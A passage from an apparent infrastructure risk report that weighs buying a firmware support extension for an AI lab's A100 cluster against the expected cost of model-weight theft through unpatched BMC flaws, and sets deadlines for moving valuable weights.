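| GPU driver, R580 | June 2028 | A newer branch that supports the A100 |

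Ubuntu's support ends first, but the lab can solve that by upgrading. For the GPU driver, endoflife.date lists a new long-term branch, R620, with security fixes until November 2029, though the lab should confirm that R620 supports the A100. The lab has no similar upgrade for the firmware, so without a support extension the cluster will run for 550 days with no BMC fixes.

Suppose serious flaws in the BMC or system firmware appear independently, once a year on average. The chance of at least one during the 550 days is 78%. On average, the cluster would spend about 266 of those days with a public flaw that the lab can't fix.

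An extension wouldn't remove all of that exposure, because each fix still takes time to arrive and reach every server. At 56.5 days per flaw, as in the earlier 4,000-host example, about 85 days of exposure would remain, so the extension would avoid about 180. If the cluster holds weights whose theft would cost $1 billion, and the daily chance of theft through such a flaw is one in 100,000, the expected loss over those 180 days is $1.8 million. An extension at $2,000 a server, or $1 million in total, would be worth buying.

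If the cluster runs only public models and a break-in would cost $20 million, the expected cost of the same 180 days is $36,000, and the extension isn't worth the money. Moving the valuable models to supported servers is then better than paying for the extension, provided the lab has room for them there.

New GPU servers can take months to arrive, so the lab should ask for a price by the end of 2026. If it has no signed extension by 30 June 2027, it should take the valuable weights off the cluster that day. The servers can then run public models in isolation until the end of 2028.
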